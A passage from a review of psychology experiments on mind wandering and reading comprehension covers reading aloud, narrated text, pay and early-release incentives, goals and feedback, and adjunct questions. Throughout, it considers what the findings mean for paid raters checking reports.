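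On these accounts, readers should catch a larger share of their own lapses when reading aloud than when reading silently if hearing their voice gives them more signs of a lapse, but a smaller share if speaking occupies their inner speech. Neither team asked readers to report lapses unprompted, although Franklin and colleagues suggest doing so.

In Franklin and colleagues' experiment, readers kept reading aloud with nearly normal intonation when their minds wandered. In a follow-up, each of 26 people listened to a recording of one of two readers who had reported mind wandering at half of the probes, and judged at each probe whether the reader's mind had wandered. They were right 52.7 per cent of the time, not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.07). An employer who asked raters to record themselves reading could therefore check that they had spoken the words, but could hardly tell by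 listening whether they had taken them in.

A computer could detect slightly more. Franklin and colleagues measured volume and pitch in the ten sentences before each probe for the 31 readers who reported at least one lapse. When readers were off task, their volume varied less (0.94 against 0.97, relative to each reader's own recording) and was slightly higher on average. Their pitch did not change. Franklin and colleagues compare the louder voice to that of someone speaking with headphones on.

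Variation in volume also predicted comprehension. For 18 of the comprehension questions, the answer was in a particular sentence, and readers' volume varied less on that sentence when they later got the question wrong (0.87) than when they got it right (0.96). Franklin and colleagues call these effects large, with a d of about 1, but the averages and spreads they report for on-task and off-task reading give a d nearer 0.5.

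Franklin and colleagues hope that software could use these signals to interrupt a lapse as it happens. However, they found differences between averages and did not test how often a program would correctly identify a single lapse. An interface that interrupts attentive readers too often could reduce attention overall.

The two experiments also gave different results on whether lapses during reading aloud harm memory. At Waterloo, mind wandering had almost no correlation with memory when people read aloud (−0.08 and 0.01 in the two samples), although the correlation was clear for silent reading and listening. In Franklin and colleagues' experiment, the correlation was −0.51 for reading aloud and −0.16 for silent reading. The Waterloo test can't fully explain the missing correlation for reading aloud, since the same kind of true-or-false questions showed one for silent readers.

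### Better memory for the wording

Even if reading aloud doesn't reduce mind wandering, it could help people remember what they read. People remember material better when they have spoken it than when they have read it silently, which psychologists call the production effect. Most of the evidence comes from word lists. In *Reading text aloud benefits memory but not comprehension*, Roberts, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect in four experiments with short passages from reading tests.

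Each participant read some passages aloud and others silently, and answered five multiple-choice questions after each passage. Memory questions tested facts that the passage stated in similar words, such as what children in simple societies need to learn. Comprehension questions required making an inference or understanding the text as a whole, such as noticing that a paragraph makes its point through contrast.

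| Experiment | Readers | Memory, aloud and silent | d | Comprehension, aloud and silent | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (laboratory) | 47 | 81% and 72% | 0.60 | 80% and 74% | 0.32 |
| 2 (online) | 64 | 81% and 74% | 0.34 | 82% and 81% | 0.04 |
| 3 (online) | 151 | 85% and 81% | 0.29 | 87% and 85% | 0.14 |
| 4 (online) | 131 | not tested | | 54% and 52% | 0.12 |

Reading aloud improved answers to memory questions in every experiment, but significantly improved answers to comprehension questions only in the first. Roberts and colleagues conclude that reading aloud helps memory but not comprehension.

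Their conclusion is probably a little too strong. Comprehension was slightly better after reading aloud in all four experiments, and the effects average about 0.14 when weighted by the number of readers. With 393 readers, an average that large would be unlikely if reading aloud made no difference. The memory effects average about 0.36, but in the three experiments that used both kinds of question, the benefit was not significantly larger for memory than for comprehension. The data are consistent with a gain in comprehension of around two percentage points, which few people would notice.

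Roberts and colleagues attribute the memory gain to distinctiveness. In their account, saying a sentence adds a memory of having said it, which helps the reader recognise the wording later but doesn't help with unstated inferences. They also considered whether speaking strengthens memory of the whole passage, but that should have helped with both kinds of question. Extra reading time probably doesn't explain the gain, because in earlier word-list experiments the benefit remained when people studied the silent words for longer.

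If reading aloud helps because the spoken text stands out, reading a whole report aloud may achieve little. Roberts and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which people read some paragraphs or sentences aloud and others silently, and remembered the spoken parts better. In a third, people read passages either entirely aloud or entirely silently, and reading aloud did not help them recall a paragraph or tell original sentences from altered ones. Reading only the key passages aloud might therefore be more useful, as well as quicker. Separate experiments are needed to test whether reading aloud also helps people find errors.

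Readers may not choose to read aloud without a prompt. In the second experiment, participants did not notice that reading aloud was helping them. They expected to score 59 per cent on passages they had read aloud and 64 per cent on those they had read silently, though the difference was not significant.

The first experiment was also the only one with an experimenter in the room. Roberts and colleagues suggest that reading in front of someone may be mildly stressful, and that a little stress can improve performance. Many paid raters work alone at a computer, like the participants in the online experiments, so the smaller effects found online are a better guide for them.

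### Listening to the text instead

Software could read a text aloud and spare raters the effort of speaking, but listening without seeing the text seems to be a poor substitute for reading. At Waterloo, listening alone produced the most mind wandering, and memory scores were about nine points lower than after reading aloud. Kopp and D'Mello (2015), in *The Impact of Modality on Mind Wandering during Comprehension*, also found the most mind wandering with audio alone in three experiments.

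The gap can be much smaller. In *When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes* (Steindorf, Pink and colleagues, 2023), 175 people read or listened to a German version of the same Holmes story online. Without added noise, listeners were off task at 19 per cent of probes and readers at 16 per cent, and the overall difference between listening and reading was not significant. Readers got more factual questions right (10.0 out of 12, against 9.1). Their advantage might have been larger with an ordinary page, because the text appeared in short pieces timed to match the recording and they could not slow down or go back.

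Showing the text while a voice reads it makes up for most of the disadvantage of listening. In two of Kopp and D'Mello's experiments with the Holmes story, people who had both text and audio mind-wandered about as often as people who read at their own pace. With Thoreau's *Walden*, a less gripping text, fast readers found their minds wandered more than people with text and audio did. A voice that sets the pace may therefore help people who would otherwise rush through dull material, which is a risk in rating work.

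Bonifacci, Colombini and colleagues tested a similar combination in *Text-to-speech applications to reduce mind wandering in students with dyslexia*, with 70 Italian children aged 8 to 13, of whom 20 had dyslexia (a difficulty with reading words accurately and fluently). Each child read one story of about 290 words silently and followed another while a voice read it and the screen highlighted each word. At eight probes, the children rated how focused they were from 1 to 5.

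The children understood the story better with the voice, whether or not they had dyslexia. The gain in focus came mainly from the children with dyslexia, who reported less focus than the others when reading silently but about as much as them with the voice. The researchers think the voice saved these children the effort of decoding words and left them more attention for the story.

The comprehension result may partly reflect a better understanding of the questions, because the voice also read out the questions and answers for the story it had narrated. The texts were also far shorter than anything a rater would get. The experiment gives some reason to offer a narrating voice to adults who read slowly, such as those with dyslexia or those working in a second language, but it tested only children, and those who read fluently reported little or no gain in focus.

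## Pay, goals and instructions: experiments that changed the reader's motive

Pay, goals and instructions are meant to make people want to attend to the material, without changing it or adding a task such as answering quizzes or reading aloud. They can work only if lapses of attention depend partly on motive. Many psychologists have treated mind wandering as involuntary, and if it always were, a bonus would do little to reduce it.

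But some lapses are deliberate. A reader bored by a report may decide to plan the weekend while their eyes carry on down the page. Researchers call this intentional mind wandering, and they measure it by asking at each thought probe whether any drifting was on purpose. In 1995 the psychologist Leonard Giambra predicted that motive would affect intentional lapses but not unintentional ones. If he was right, pay should help raters who drift on purpose more than raters who are trying to concentrate and failing.

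### Motivated readers drift less

Unsworth and McMillan (2013), in *Mind wandering and reading comprehension*, found that people who were more motivated to do well on a reading task reported less mind wandering during it. Ability doesn't seem to explain the link. Robison (2018), in *Regulating Mind-Wandering and Sustained Attention with Goal-Setting, Feedback, and Incentives*, notes that people with more working memory capacity also mind-wander less, but that this capacity is unrelated to motivation in such studies.

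A correlation like this could arise in several ways. Unsworth and McMillan asked about motivation at the end of the task, when readers whose minds had wandered could easily conclude that they hadn't been trying. An interesting text might also raise motivation and hold attention without one causing the other. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to give randomly chosen readers a stronger motive and compare them with the rest.

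### The chance to leave early

Seli, Schacter and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing participant motivation reduces rates of intentional and unintentional mind wandering*, tried to raise motivation in a task that involved no reading. They asked 101 undergraduates to press the space bar in time with a tone that sounded every 1.3 seconds. Everyone expected the session to last an hour, but about half the students also heard that a computer would check their performance after 30 minutes and let them leave with full course credit if they had done well enough. The session ended for everyone after 900 tones, or about 30 minutes.

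Students who hoped to leave early reported mind wandering at 49 per cent of the 18 probes, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The effect size, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, is about 1. Contrary to Giambra's prediction, both kinds of lapse were less common among the students who hoped to leave early. Their intentional lapses were at 16 per cent rather than 26, and their unintentional ones at 33 rather than 42. Seli and colleagues suggest that motivated people keep their attention more firmly on the task, so other thoughts have less chance to intrude.

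The students with a reward also performed better, missing about 9 of the 900 tones against about 30 in the other group and tapping more steadily (d = 0.55). There is little evidence that they tapped better because they drifted less. How often a student reported drifting was almost unrelated to how steadily they tapped (correlations of 0.03 for intentional and 0.10 for unintentional lapses), and Seli and colleagues could link fewer intentional lapses only to fewer missed tones. Someone who wants to go home may tap more carefully and daydream less, without either causing the other.

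Even when they could earn a reward, students were letting their minds wander on purpose at 16 per cent of probes. They had rated their motivation at 5.4 out of 7, so they weren't indifferent. Seli and colleagues think people may not realise how much harm lapses do, or may judge that a few lapses won't matter on an easy task. Raters reading a fluent report could make the same judgement.

Early release also suits a task that runs at a fixed speed, such as tapping along to 900 tones. Readers given the same offer could finish sooner by reading faster, so an employer who let raters go home once they had finished would reward skimming unless the quality check was good.

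Money may work in a similar way. Seli and colleagues cite an experiment in *The role of mind-wandering in measurements of general aptitude* (Mrazek, Smallwood and colleagues, 2012), where people who could earn money for doing well on a laboratory task reported less mind wandering. Mrazek and colleagues did not measure motivation, so they could not check whether the money worked by raising it.

### Fifty cents for each right answer

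In *Understanding How Motivation Impacts Learning through Mind Wandering*, a doctoral thesis from McMaster University, Pachai (2019) tested payment as an incentive, using recorded lectures. Lectures are closer to reading than tapping is, because people have to understand and remember the material. The lectures came from the university's introductory psychology course, and each was followed by a test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Students in the reward group knew beforehand that they would earn 50 cents for every right answer. At the scores they reached, that came to about $6 for a session of roughly an hour.

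In the first experiment, 77 students watched a 33-minute lecture on hunger, taste and smell. At six probes they wrote down whether they were on task, mind-wandering on purpose or mind-wandering by accident. The reward group reported less intentional mind-wandering, with an effect size of about 0.55 calculated from the test statistic, but no less of the unintentional kind. The reward group scored 60 per cent on the test and the control group 56 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

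This result fits Giambra's prediction, but some of the drop in intentional lapses could come from how students reported them. A student who is being paid to learn may not like to admit having ignored the lecture on purpose, and may call the same lapse an accident. Unintentional lapses were slightly more common in the reward group, though not significantly so, and Pachai notes that she would have found no effect of the reward if she had only counted total lapses.

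Pachai tested up to six students at a time, and everyone in a session was in the same condition. A noisy neighbour or a broken heater would then affect only one condition, so the 77 students are somewhat weaker evidence than 77 students tested individually.

A second experiment, with 59 new students, gave clearer results for attention. The reward group reported lapses of either kind at 35 per cent of probes and the control group at 48 per cent (d ≈ 0.55). Test scores again did not differ reliably.

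The drop in lapses may still be useful but, as with the lecture quizzes, a drop of this size should raise scores only slightly. The correlation of −0.45 between mind wandering and scores in that session implies a gain of at most about four percentage points, and Pachai would have needed around 250 people in each group, rather than 30, to detect it reliably.

The same students watched another lecture a day or two later, this time with no chance to earn money. Psychologists have long worried that rewards reduce people's own interest in a task, so that they try less hard once the rewards stop. Pachai saw no sign of this. The former reward group still reported somewhat fewer lapses than the control group, though the difference was not significant, and scored 62 per cent on the test against the control group's 46.

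It is strange that there was no gain while the money was on offer and a large one (d of about 1.1) after it had gone. Pachai points out that the control group's scores had dropped from 54 per cent in the first session, whereas the reward group's held steady. She suggests that the payments had shown the rewarded students that they were good at the task, or that they still hoped to be paid. The degrees of freedom she reports, which depend on the number of people analysed, imply that the analysis of test scores included only 38 of the 59 students. With so few people and no advance prediction of the result, chance is at least as good an explanation.

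In the largest of the three experiments, 95 students watched a lecture of about 25 minutes on how people perceive shapes, and the same reward of 50 cents per right answer made no overall difference to mind wandering or test scores. Pachai then divided the students into thirds by how much negative emotion they reported on a questionnaire. Among the third with the most, the reward group was mind wandering at 36 per cent of probes and the control group at 54 per cent. Among the third with the least, the reward group was mind wandering at 35 per cent of probes and the control group at 27 per cent. The money seemed to help students with the most negative emotion pay attention, and perhaps distracted those with the least.

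Pachai had expected the first half of that result but not the second. She also gave the questionnaire after the lecture, when the prospect of money could have affected how students described their feelings. The split is worth testing again, but it is a weak basis for offering bonuses only to students who report negative feelings.

### A reward that backfired

Pachai also tried early release as a reward, in an experiment with 43 students. The reward group heard that the test after the lecture had 40 questions, but that anyone who got at least 14 of the first 20 right could leave then. These students reported mind wandering on 53 per cent of probes, compared with 41 per cent in the control group. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.067), and test scores were about the same.

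Pachai thinks the offer made students anxious, since negative moods tend to go with mind wandering. Her next experiment measured anxiety as a lasting trait of each student, so it did not test whether the offer itself caused stress. A simpler problem is that the control group expected only 20 questions, while the reward group expected 20 more unless they earned the right to skip them. In Seli and colleagues' experiment, both groups expected to spend an hour, and the offer could only shorten that time.

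Anyone setting pay for raters could make the same mistake. Even at the same hourly rate, an expected bonus can feel like a gain, while a threshold that triggers extra work feels like a penalty.

Pachai's thesis also includes a much larger study of quizzes as a way to motivate students. The 1,515 students in a live introductory psychology course had periods of lectures with two quiz questions spread through the 50 minutes, with both questions at the end, or with none. Unintentional lapses were slightly less common with quizzes (17 per cent of probes with spread-out questions and 16 with questions at the end, against 19 with none). But intentional lapses rose from 14 to 17 per cent when the questions were spread out. In total, students' minds wandered at about 34 per cent of probes with spread-out questions, 30 with questions at the end and 33 with none.

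In the arrangement closest to the laboratory's interpolated tests, quizzes did not reduce mind wandering, although Pachai summarises the study as showing that they did. Perhaps students who had just answered a question felt free to relax until the next one. The quizzes were also much less substantial than the two-minute quizzes Szpunar and colleagues used. Still, this study had by far the largest sample of any of these lecture experiments, and it supports the view that a couple of questions do little.

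Averaged over all three arrangements, students in the live course reported lapses at about 31 per cent of probes, compared with 48 per cent for the unpaid control group in Pachai's second money experiment. The live lecturer and familiar room could account for some of that gap, but so could the marks at stake. Laboratory volunteers usually get course credit for turning up, however poorly they concentrate. Raters who already earn a wage and can lose the work may be more like the students in the course. If so, they would have fewer lapses for a bonus to prevent than the laboratory volunteers had.

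### Paying readers to notice their own lapses

Zedelius and colleagues hid gibberish in a short story and paid readers for noticing their own lapses in attention rather than for reading well. The problem with paying people to report lapses is that they can invent them.

Their solution is known as a bogus pipeline, which means persuading people that a machine can check what they say. They fixed a fake eye-tracker under the screen, made from part of a record player, a dark lens, a red light and a cable, and took students through a fake calibration. They explained, truthfully, that researchers can detect mind wandering from pupils and eye movements. Then they divided the students into four groups:

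- The control group read without the fake device.
- The monitoring group believed the device was watching them but could earn no bonus.
- The accuracy group also believed in the device, and could earn up to $5 on top of the $10 everyone received. Each lapse they reported that the machine "confirmed" would earn a point, and each false report would lose one.
- The self-catch group had the same offer, plus extra points for catching more of their lapses before a probe did.

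Everyone who could earn the bonus received all of it in the end.

The accuracy group reported the most lapses unprompted, not the self-catch group as Zedelius and colleagues had predicted. The planned comparison between the self-catch group and the other three groups combined was not significant (p = 0.34). Judging from the confidence intervals, readers in the accuracy group each caught about five more lapses on average than readers in the control group. But the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the averages, so it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. If the result holds, paying people to be accurate about their attention makes them watch it more closely, and also asking them to find more lapses adds nothing.

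The fake device did seem to make the reports more trustworthy. A reader who drifts a lot should both catch more lapses and miss more of the gibberish. The correlation between the two was 0.34 in the control group, 0.72 in the monitoring group and 0.75 in the accuracy group. Only the accuracy group's correlation was significantly higher than the control group's (p = 0.02; for the monitoring group, p = 0.06). The self-catch group's correlation was 0.53, perhaps because some readers were so keen to catch lapses that they counted doubtful ones.

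The extra self-catching did not help people notice the gibberish. The two bonus groups missed 1.2 and 1.7 passages on average, and the control group missed 0.7. Zedelius and colleagues report an average comprehension score of 80 per cent across all groups, without comparing them, so we can't tell whether the bonus helped people understand the story.

The way Zedelius and colleagues excluded participants makes the other results harder to trust. After the session, they asked the students in the three groups with the device whether they had doubted it, and dropped 30 of about 100 for being too suspicious. The control group had no device to doubt and lost nobody at this step. The experiment therefore compared students who believed what the experimenters told them with students who had not been screened for suspicion.

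The probe results are also odd. Readers in the accuracy group reported lapses at nearly two fewer of the 12 probes than the control group did, an apparent gain in attention. But in the published tables, control readers who reported more lapses at probes missed fewer gibberish passages (a correlation of −0.58). Either those readers were unusual or the scoring was reversed at some point. Until someone repeats the experiment, the probe result is weak evidence.

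An employer could not keep up this trick for long because raters would talk to one another, and deceiving staff about surveillance would be hard to defend. A real eye-tracker would avoid the deception, but readers would still have to accept being watched. The more usable finding is that some people monitor their own attention better when they think someone can check their answers.

### Goals and feedback

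Goals cost an employer less than bonuses do. In industrial psychology, Locke and Latham have argued for decades that people perform better with a specific and difficult target than with a vague instruction to do their best. On their account, a target helps people attend to the task, try harder, keep trying and look for better methods, all of which readers fail to do in a long session.

Robison's dissertation tested this with a reaction-time task. A row of zeros on the screen started counting up like a stopwatch after an unpredictable wait of two to ten seconds, and students pressed a key as soon as they noticed. During the half-hour task, they were asked 20 times what they were thinking about. In the first experiment, each of 105 students had one of three goals: to respond as fast as possible, to keep their average below 300 milliseconds, or to keep it below 800. In earlier work, only about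 one person in ten had met the 300-millisecond goal, while everyone had met the 800-millisecond goal.

| | No specific goal | Hard goal | Easy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reaction time (milliseconds) | 405 | 376 | 397 |
| Probes answered "mind wandering", on purpose or not | 36% | 34% | 37% |
| Probes answered "totally focused" | 18% | 17% | 18% |

The hard goal made people slightly faster than no goal (d of about 0.5), although speed did not differ significantly across the three groups. The hard goal had no effect on mind wandering. Motivation, alertness and pupil size (Robison's measure of arousal and effort) fell at the same rate in every group.

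Perhaps the most useful result is that few students named their target when Robison asked them afterwards what their goal had been. Only 9 of the 35 with the hard goal mentioned 300 milliseconds, and only 1 of the 35 with the easy goal mentioned 800. Most had forgotten the number or never adopted it. They saw their time after each response but not their running average, so they had no easy way to tell whether they were meeting the target. Participants could forget a line of instructions at the top of a rating task just as easily.

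Robison's second experiment added feedback on performance, which improved performance and reduced mind wandering whether or not students had a specific goal. Earlier research on combining goals and feedback is mixed. Robison describes a study of clerical work by Erez (1977) in which goals and feedback helped only when combined, and one by Warm and colleagues (1974) in which feedback sped up people's reactions even when it was false. If false feedback works, it must work by motivating people, since it can't teach them anything.

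Feedback is harder to give on reading than on reaction times. A computer can time a key press, but measuring how well a rater has understood a page requires asking questions about it. Marked quizzes provide that feedback, which is one reason to expect them to work better than the unmarked quizzes in several of the lecture experiments.

In the third experiment, Robison offered students cash or early release. Neither improved their reaction times, but students who could earn early release reported more motivation, more alertness and less mind wandering.

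### Do rewarded people only report fewer lapses?

Robison's third result is what a sceptic would expect, that people with something to gain say they are paying attention but perform no better. Most of the evidence that incentives reduce mind wandering consists of answers to probes, so it is open to the same objection.

The simpler version of the objection is that people lie because they think an honest answer will lose them the reward. To prevent this, Seli and colleagues told the reward group, partly in capitals, that reports of mind wandering would not affect early release, and that a student could mind-wander the whole time and still leave early if they tapped well. They also asked both groups to be honest, because Vinski and Watter (2012), in *Priming honesty reduces subjective bias in self-report measures of mind-wandering*, had found that people report fewer lapses after reading words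 related to honesty. Mentioning honesty to only one group could have produced a difference by itself. Pachai's students had less reason to lie, since their money depended only on the test.

Instructions do much less to prevent the subtler version, in which people adjust their answers to match the sort of participant they are supposed to be. A student who has accepted money to learn from a lecture has a reason to feel attentive and to describe a borderline moment as "on task", whatever the experimenter promises about how the answers will be used.

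The best protection is a measure that doesn't rely on self-reports. Only some of the experiments had one, and results on these measures differed between experiments.

| Experiment | Task | Reward | Reported lapses | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seli and colleagues | Tapping to a tone | Early release | 49%, against 67% | Steadier, with fewer missed tones |
| Pachai, 77 students | Lecture | 50 cents per right answer | Fewer intentional ones only | No reliable gain |
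| Pachai, 59 students | Lecture | 50 cents per right answer | 35%, against 48% | No reliable gain while paid |
| Pachai, 95 students | Lecture | 50 cents per right answer | No overall difference | No gain |
| Pachai, 43 students | Lecture | Shorter test | 53%, against 41% | No gain |
| Robison, third experiment | Reaction times | Cash or early release | Fewer, with early release | No gain |
| Zedelius and colleagues | Short story | Up to $5 for accurate reports | Fewer at probes, with doubtful scoring | No better at spotting gibberish |

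Only Seli and colleagues found that reports and performance improved together. The missed tones show that the reward made people try harder, because students couldn't improve that measure by describing themselves favorably. They don't show that the reported drop of 18 points is accurate, because students' reports hardly predicted how steadily they tapped. Some of the drop is probably real and some may be politeness, but the data don't show how much of each.

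The experiments in which performance did not improve do not prove the objection either. A 20-question test can easily miss small differences between groups of about 20 to 50 students, and the story that Zedelius and colleagues used was too easy for anyone to miss much. Pachai's four-point gain in the first experiment is about the size one would expect from either a modest improvement in attention or chance.

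Eye movements could help to show whether pay reduces mindless reading or only changes what readers report. Schad and colleagues found that when readers were about to miss an error, their eyes stopped lingering at the ends of sentences. An experimenter could offer half of the readers money for their scores on a later test, record everyone's eye movements, and probe their thoughts as usual. If pay changes only what people say, the paid readers will report fewer lapses than the unpaid readers, but their eyes will pass quickly over the ends of sentences just as often. The experiment would need about 175 readers in each group to detect an effect of d = 0.3, the size that quizzes seem to have. That is several times as many as any of these reward experiments had.

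## Questions placed in written text: experiments that measured learning

Educational psychologists began testing questions printed in a text in the 1960s, well before reading researchers commonly interrupted people to ask what they were thinking about. They have since run dozens of experiments, nearly all of which measured what readers learned. The results show fairly clearly which parts of a text a question helps readers learn, but they show much less about whether it stops their minds from wandering.

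### Rothkopf's experiment

Ernst Rothkopf, a psychologist at Bell Laboratories, wanted to know whether questions improve reading in general or only help people remember the facts being tested. In *Learning from Written Instructive Materials* (1966), he gave students a long text in sections. Some groups answered questions before each section and others after it, and he showed only some groups the correct answers. A control group read the text without questions.

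Everyone then took two tests. One repeated the questions from the text, and the other, the general test, covered different details. One question can reveal the answer to another, so Rothkopf had a separate group practise the questions without reading the text. Their scores on the general test did not improve. He concluded that any gain the readers made on that test must come from a change in how they read.

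Andy Matuschak, who designs software for learning from text, reports in his notes on the experiment that students who answered questions after each section did much better on the general test than the control group, while students who answered them beforehand did not. The result for the group that answered questions afterwards and then saw the correct answers just missed statistical significance, but that group had only 21 students.

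Rothkopf's explanation was that people adapt their reading to the questions they are asked. For example, someone who has just failed to recall a date may read the next section more slowly and look out for dates. He called the questions "test-like events", and he called anything readers do that helps them learn "mathemagenic", from Greek roots meaning roughly "giving birth to learning". *Mathemagenic Processing and Ernie Rothkopf* (2006), a blog post, argues that the idea became central to thinking about learning, although the word did not last.

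Rothkopf gave one group of students no questions and only told them to read slowly and carefully. On the general test, they beat the control group by about as much as the students who answered questions after each section.

Rothkopf replied that questions have a second benefit, because they also teach the facts they ask about. On the repeated questions, students who had answered them after each section and seen the correct answers scored about twice as well as students who had only received the instruction. The second benefit matters in a classroom, where the teacher knows which facts the students need, but it matters less to someone checking a report, unless the questions happen to ask about the parts that are wrong.

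Extra time could explain much of the gain on the general test, because the two groups that clearly learned more of the details the questions didn't cover both read slowly. The students told to read carefully spent much longer on the text than those who answered questions and saw the answers. Students who answered questions without seeing the answers also read more slowly, and Matuschak suspects that the missing answers were the reason.

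The match between the instruction and the questions is also only approximate. If the groups were all about as small as the one with 21 students, two of them could differ by half a standard deviation without the experiment detecting it. A reminder to read carefully may also work on students who see it once in an experiment but stop working on someone who sees it above every report for a month. Most of the students in Robison's reaction-time experiment could not name their target after half an hour.

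Rothkopf's check with the separate group also leaves one explanation open. Those students had not read the text, so the questions could not remind them of anything. But when students who have just read a section search their memory for one fact, they may also recall nearby facts and remember those better later. The benefit would then come from reviewing the last section, whereas in Rothkopf's account it comes from reading the next one differently. The lecture experiments separated these two explanations by testing people on a part that came after the earlier quizzes.

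### Hamaker's review

Many later experiments varied the position of the questions, their difficulty and the time available. Anderson and Biddle (1975) reviewed the early ones in *On Asking People Questions about What They are Reading*. According to Matuschak's summary, they found that questions after a section helped more consistently than questions before it, and that questions seemed to work better the closer they were to the relevant passage.

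Hamaker (1986), in *The Effects of Adjunct Questions on Prose Learning*, examined how 13 features of experiments on questions placed in text influenced their results. He separated factual questions, whose answers are stated in the text, from higher-order questions, which ask readers to apply or connect what they have read. He also sorted the final test questions by how they related to the questions in the text.

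Suppose a report on a new drug contains the question "How many patients took part in the trial?" On the final test, a repeated question asks the same thing. A related question might ask whether the trial was large enough to reveal a rare side effect. An unrelated question might ask which company makes the drug.

| Question on the final test | Factual questions before the text | Factual questions after the text | Higher-order questions |
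|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| Related | Smaller gain | Smaller gain | Gain, larger than with factual questions |
| Unrelated | Small loss | Small loss with study time held constant, gain with unlimited time | Slight gain at best |

Bangert-Drowns, Kulik and Kulik (1991) summarise the same review in *Effects of Frequent Classroom Testing* and describe the effects on unrelated questions as small for every type of question.

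The row for unrelated questions fits Rothkopf's experiment well. Factual questions after a passage helped people learn the rest of the text only when they could take as long as they liked. When time was held constant, people learned the rest slightly less well, presumably because the questions and their answers left less time for it. Raters who work to a time limit, or who earn a fixed amount per report, are closer to the second situation.

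The row for related questions is harder to explain by attention alone. If questions only made people concentrate, readers should learn more from the whole text, including parts unrelated to the questions. Matuschak makes this point in *Adjunct questions improve comprehension of related but untested content*. He grants that Rothkopf's instruction to read carefully helped with unasked details as much as the questions did, which suggests that attention is enough. But he notes that the gains in Hamaker's review are concentrated in material close to the questions. A reader who has to explain why a trial was too small probably goes back over everything the report said about the trial and skips the paragraph on the manufacturer.

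Higher-order questions seem better when the reader has to judge a text. Cerdán and colleagues (2009) compared them with simpler questions that covered the same material. According to Matuschak's notes, the two groups recalled about the same amount, but the students with higher-order questions did much better on inference questions and took less time in total. He says he doesn't understand why they were faster.

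Hamaker also found that several factors, including the readers' age and the delay before the final test, made no difference to the size of the effects. Experiments in which people could consult the text while answering had effects of about the same size as those in which they couldn't. Raters who look up the answers could turn a quiz into a second reading, but an interface may not need to hide the report while a question is on the screen, at least if the aim is to teach people what the question covers. Hamaker also found no link between the size of the effect and the distance from a question to the relevant passage, which contradicts Anderson and Biddle's impression.

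Individual experiments often found no significant effect. In *Type and position of adjunct Questions Their effects on memory and Application*, 74 eighth-grade pupils read a passage of about 450 words from a social studies textbook. Six groups received questions that differed in level and position, and their results did not differ significantly. With about 12 pupils per group, the experiment was probably too small to detect an effect below 1.2 standard deviations. Hamaker found that effects depend on the length of the text, and a text this short leaves little time for attention to lapse. In *The effects of embedded questions and elaborative interrogation questions*, inserted questions did not significantly affect people's recall of a text in their second language or their multiple-choice answers, though readers without questions recalled somewhat less on average.

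Bangert-Drowns and colleagues repeat Duchastel's earlier warning that these experiments are tightly controlled but take place in settings unlike real classrooms. The settings are also unlike rating work, because students in them read to answer questions about the text later, while raters read to decide whether the text is good.

### Questions before the text

The evidence on questions before a text is now much better than it was in 1986. St. Hilaire, Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Guessing as a learning intervention*, pooled experiments in which people tried to answer questions before studying a text or video that contained the answers. They left out experiments that showed the correct answer right after each guess, because people in those didn't have to find it themselves.

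The pooled effect was g = 0.54 (97 comparisons) for content the questions asked about and g = 0.04 (91 comparisons) for the rest. This means that about 71 in 100 people who saw the questions scored above the control group's average on the content asked about, and about 52 in 100 did so on the rest.

Suppose a long report makes 50 claims, five questions at the top cover five of them, and readers' scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The questions would raise a reader's chance of knowing each of those five claims by about 11 points, and each of the other 45 by less than one point. On average, the reader would know roughly one more claim.

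The results behind the average of 0.04 vary considerably. St. Hilaire and colleagues list ten publications in which people learned more of the unasked content after prequestions, ten in which they learned less, and nine in which prequestions made no difference. The ten that found a loss were all published in the 1970s, and the ten that found a gain were all published in 1992 or later.

Such a clear split is unlikely to be due to chance, but several things changed between the two periods. Recent experiments more often use recorded lectures. St. Hilaire and colleagues had predicted that questions would improve learning of unasked content more in video than in text, because viewers can't scan ahead for keywords as readers can, and so have to listen to everything else on the way to an answer. If that is the reason, the older and more discouraging results better indicate how much questions would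 help someone scrolling through a document. But some of the recent gains also came from written passages, and researchers in the 2010s may have been more eager to publish benefits.

*Pre-passage Questions*, a University of Illinois report, describes evidence on how readers skip. Using two measures of attention, Reynolds and his colleagues found that people spent longer on the parts of a text relevant to the questions and learned those parts better. The report also presents the view that readers process the other parts less thoroughly and remember them poorly.

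Researchers have proposed two reasons why people look for the answers. One is that they remember the questions and recognise the relevant passage when they reach it. St. Hilaire and Carpenter (2020) asked people to take notes on a video lecture after answering prequestions. People did better than the control group only on questions whose answers they had written down, and when they had failed to find an answer at all, they did no better than guessing. The benefit therefore seems to depend on finding the answer, not just on having seen the question.

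The other reason is curiosity. In a 1973 experiment about education in Bali, Bull and Dizney asked some people why the Balinese sent their daughters to train as teachers. They told others that teaching is usually a middle-class job, and asked why high-caste families sent their daughters to train for it. Only the second kind of question, which presented an apparent contradiction, improved learning. A rater should be asking similar questions, though Bull and Dizney measured memory, not whether people became more critical.

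Conceptual prequestions can also do harm. Hausman and Rhodes (2018), in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, found little benefit from such questions. To answer one, readers had to reason that more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere causes warming, which melts ice and raises sea levels. People were more likely to repeat their wrong guesses on the final test after conceptual questions than after factual ones. Showing them the correct answers, or telling them whether they were right, improved their scores on the same questions later, but Hausman and Rhodes think they had probably memorised the answers without understanding them.

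This seems to conflict with Hamaker's finding that higher-order questions help more than factual ones. The timing of the question may explain the difference, since a reader who has finished the passage can reason from it, while someone who guesses beforehand has only their existing beliefs. A rater who has committed to a guess about what a study found might also read the report's account of it less critically, or misremember it later.

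### Practice does not spread far

The questions that follow a passage work partly as recall practice, whose effects psychologists have studied far more thoroughly than those of printed questions. Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, asked whether that practice helps people use what they learned in a new context. They collected 192 effects from 122 experiments with 10,382 people in total. In each experiment, the comparison group went over the material again instead of being tested.

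Overall, testing improved performance in new contexts by d = 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.50). The gain was largest when the final test changed the question format, asked people to apply the material or draw inferences from it, or involved medical diagnoses. It was among the smallest for material that people had initially studied but not practised recalling. Claims in a report that no quiz covers fall into this group.

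Even the average may be too high, because experiments with positive results are easier to publish. When Pan and Rickard corrected for this, the predicted benefit shrank substantially. It often disappeared unless the final question called for the same answer as the practice question, the practice involved more elaborate recall, or people had done well on the practice test.

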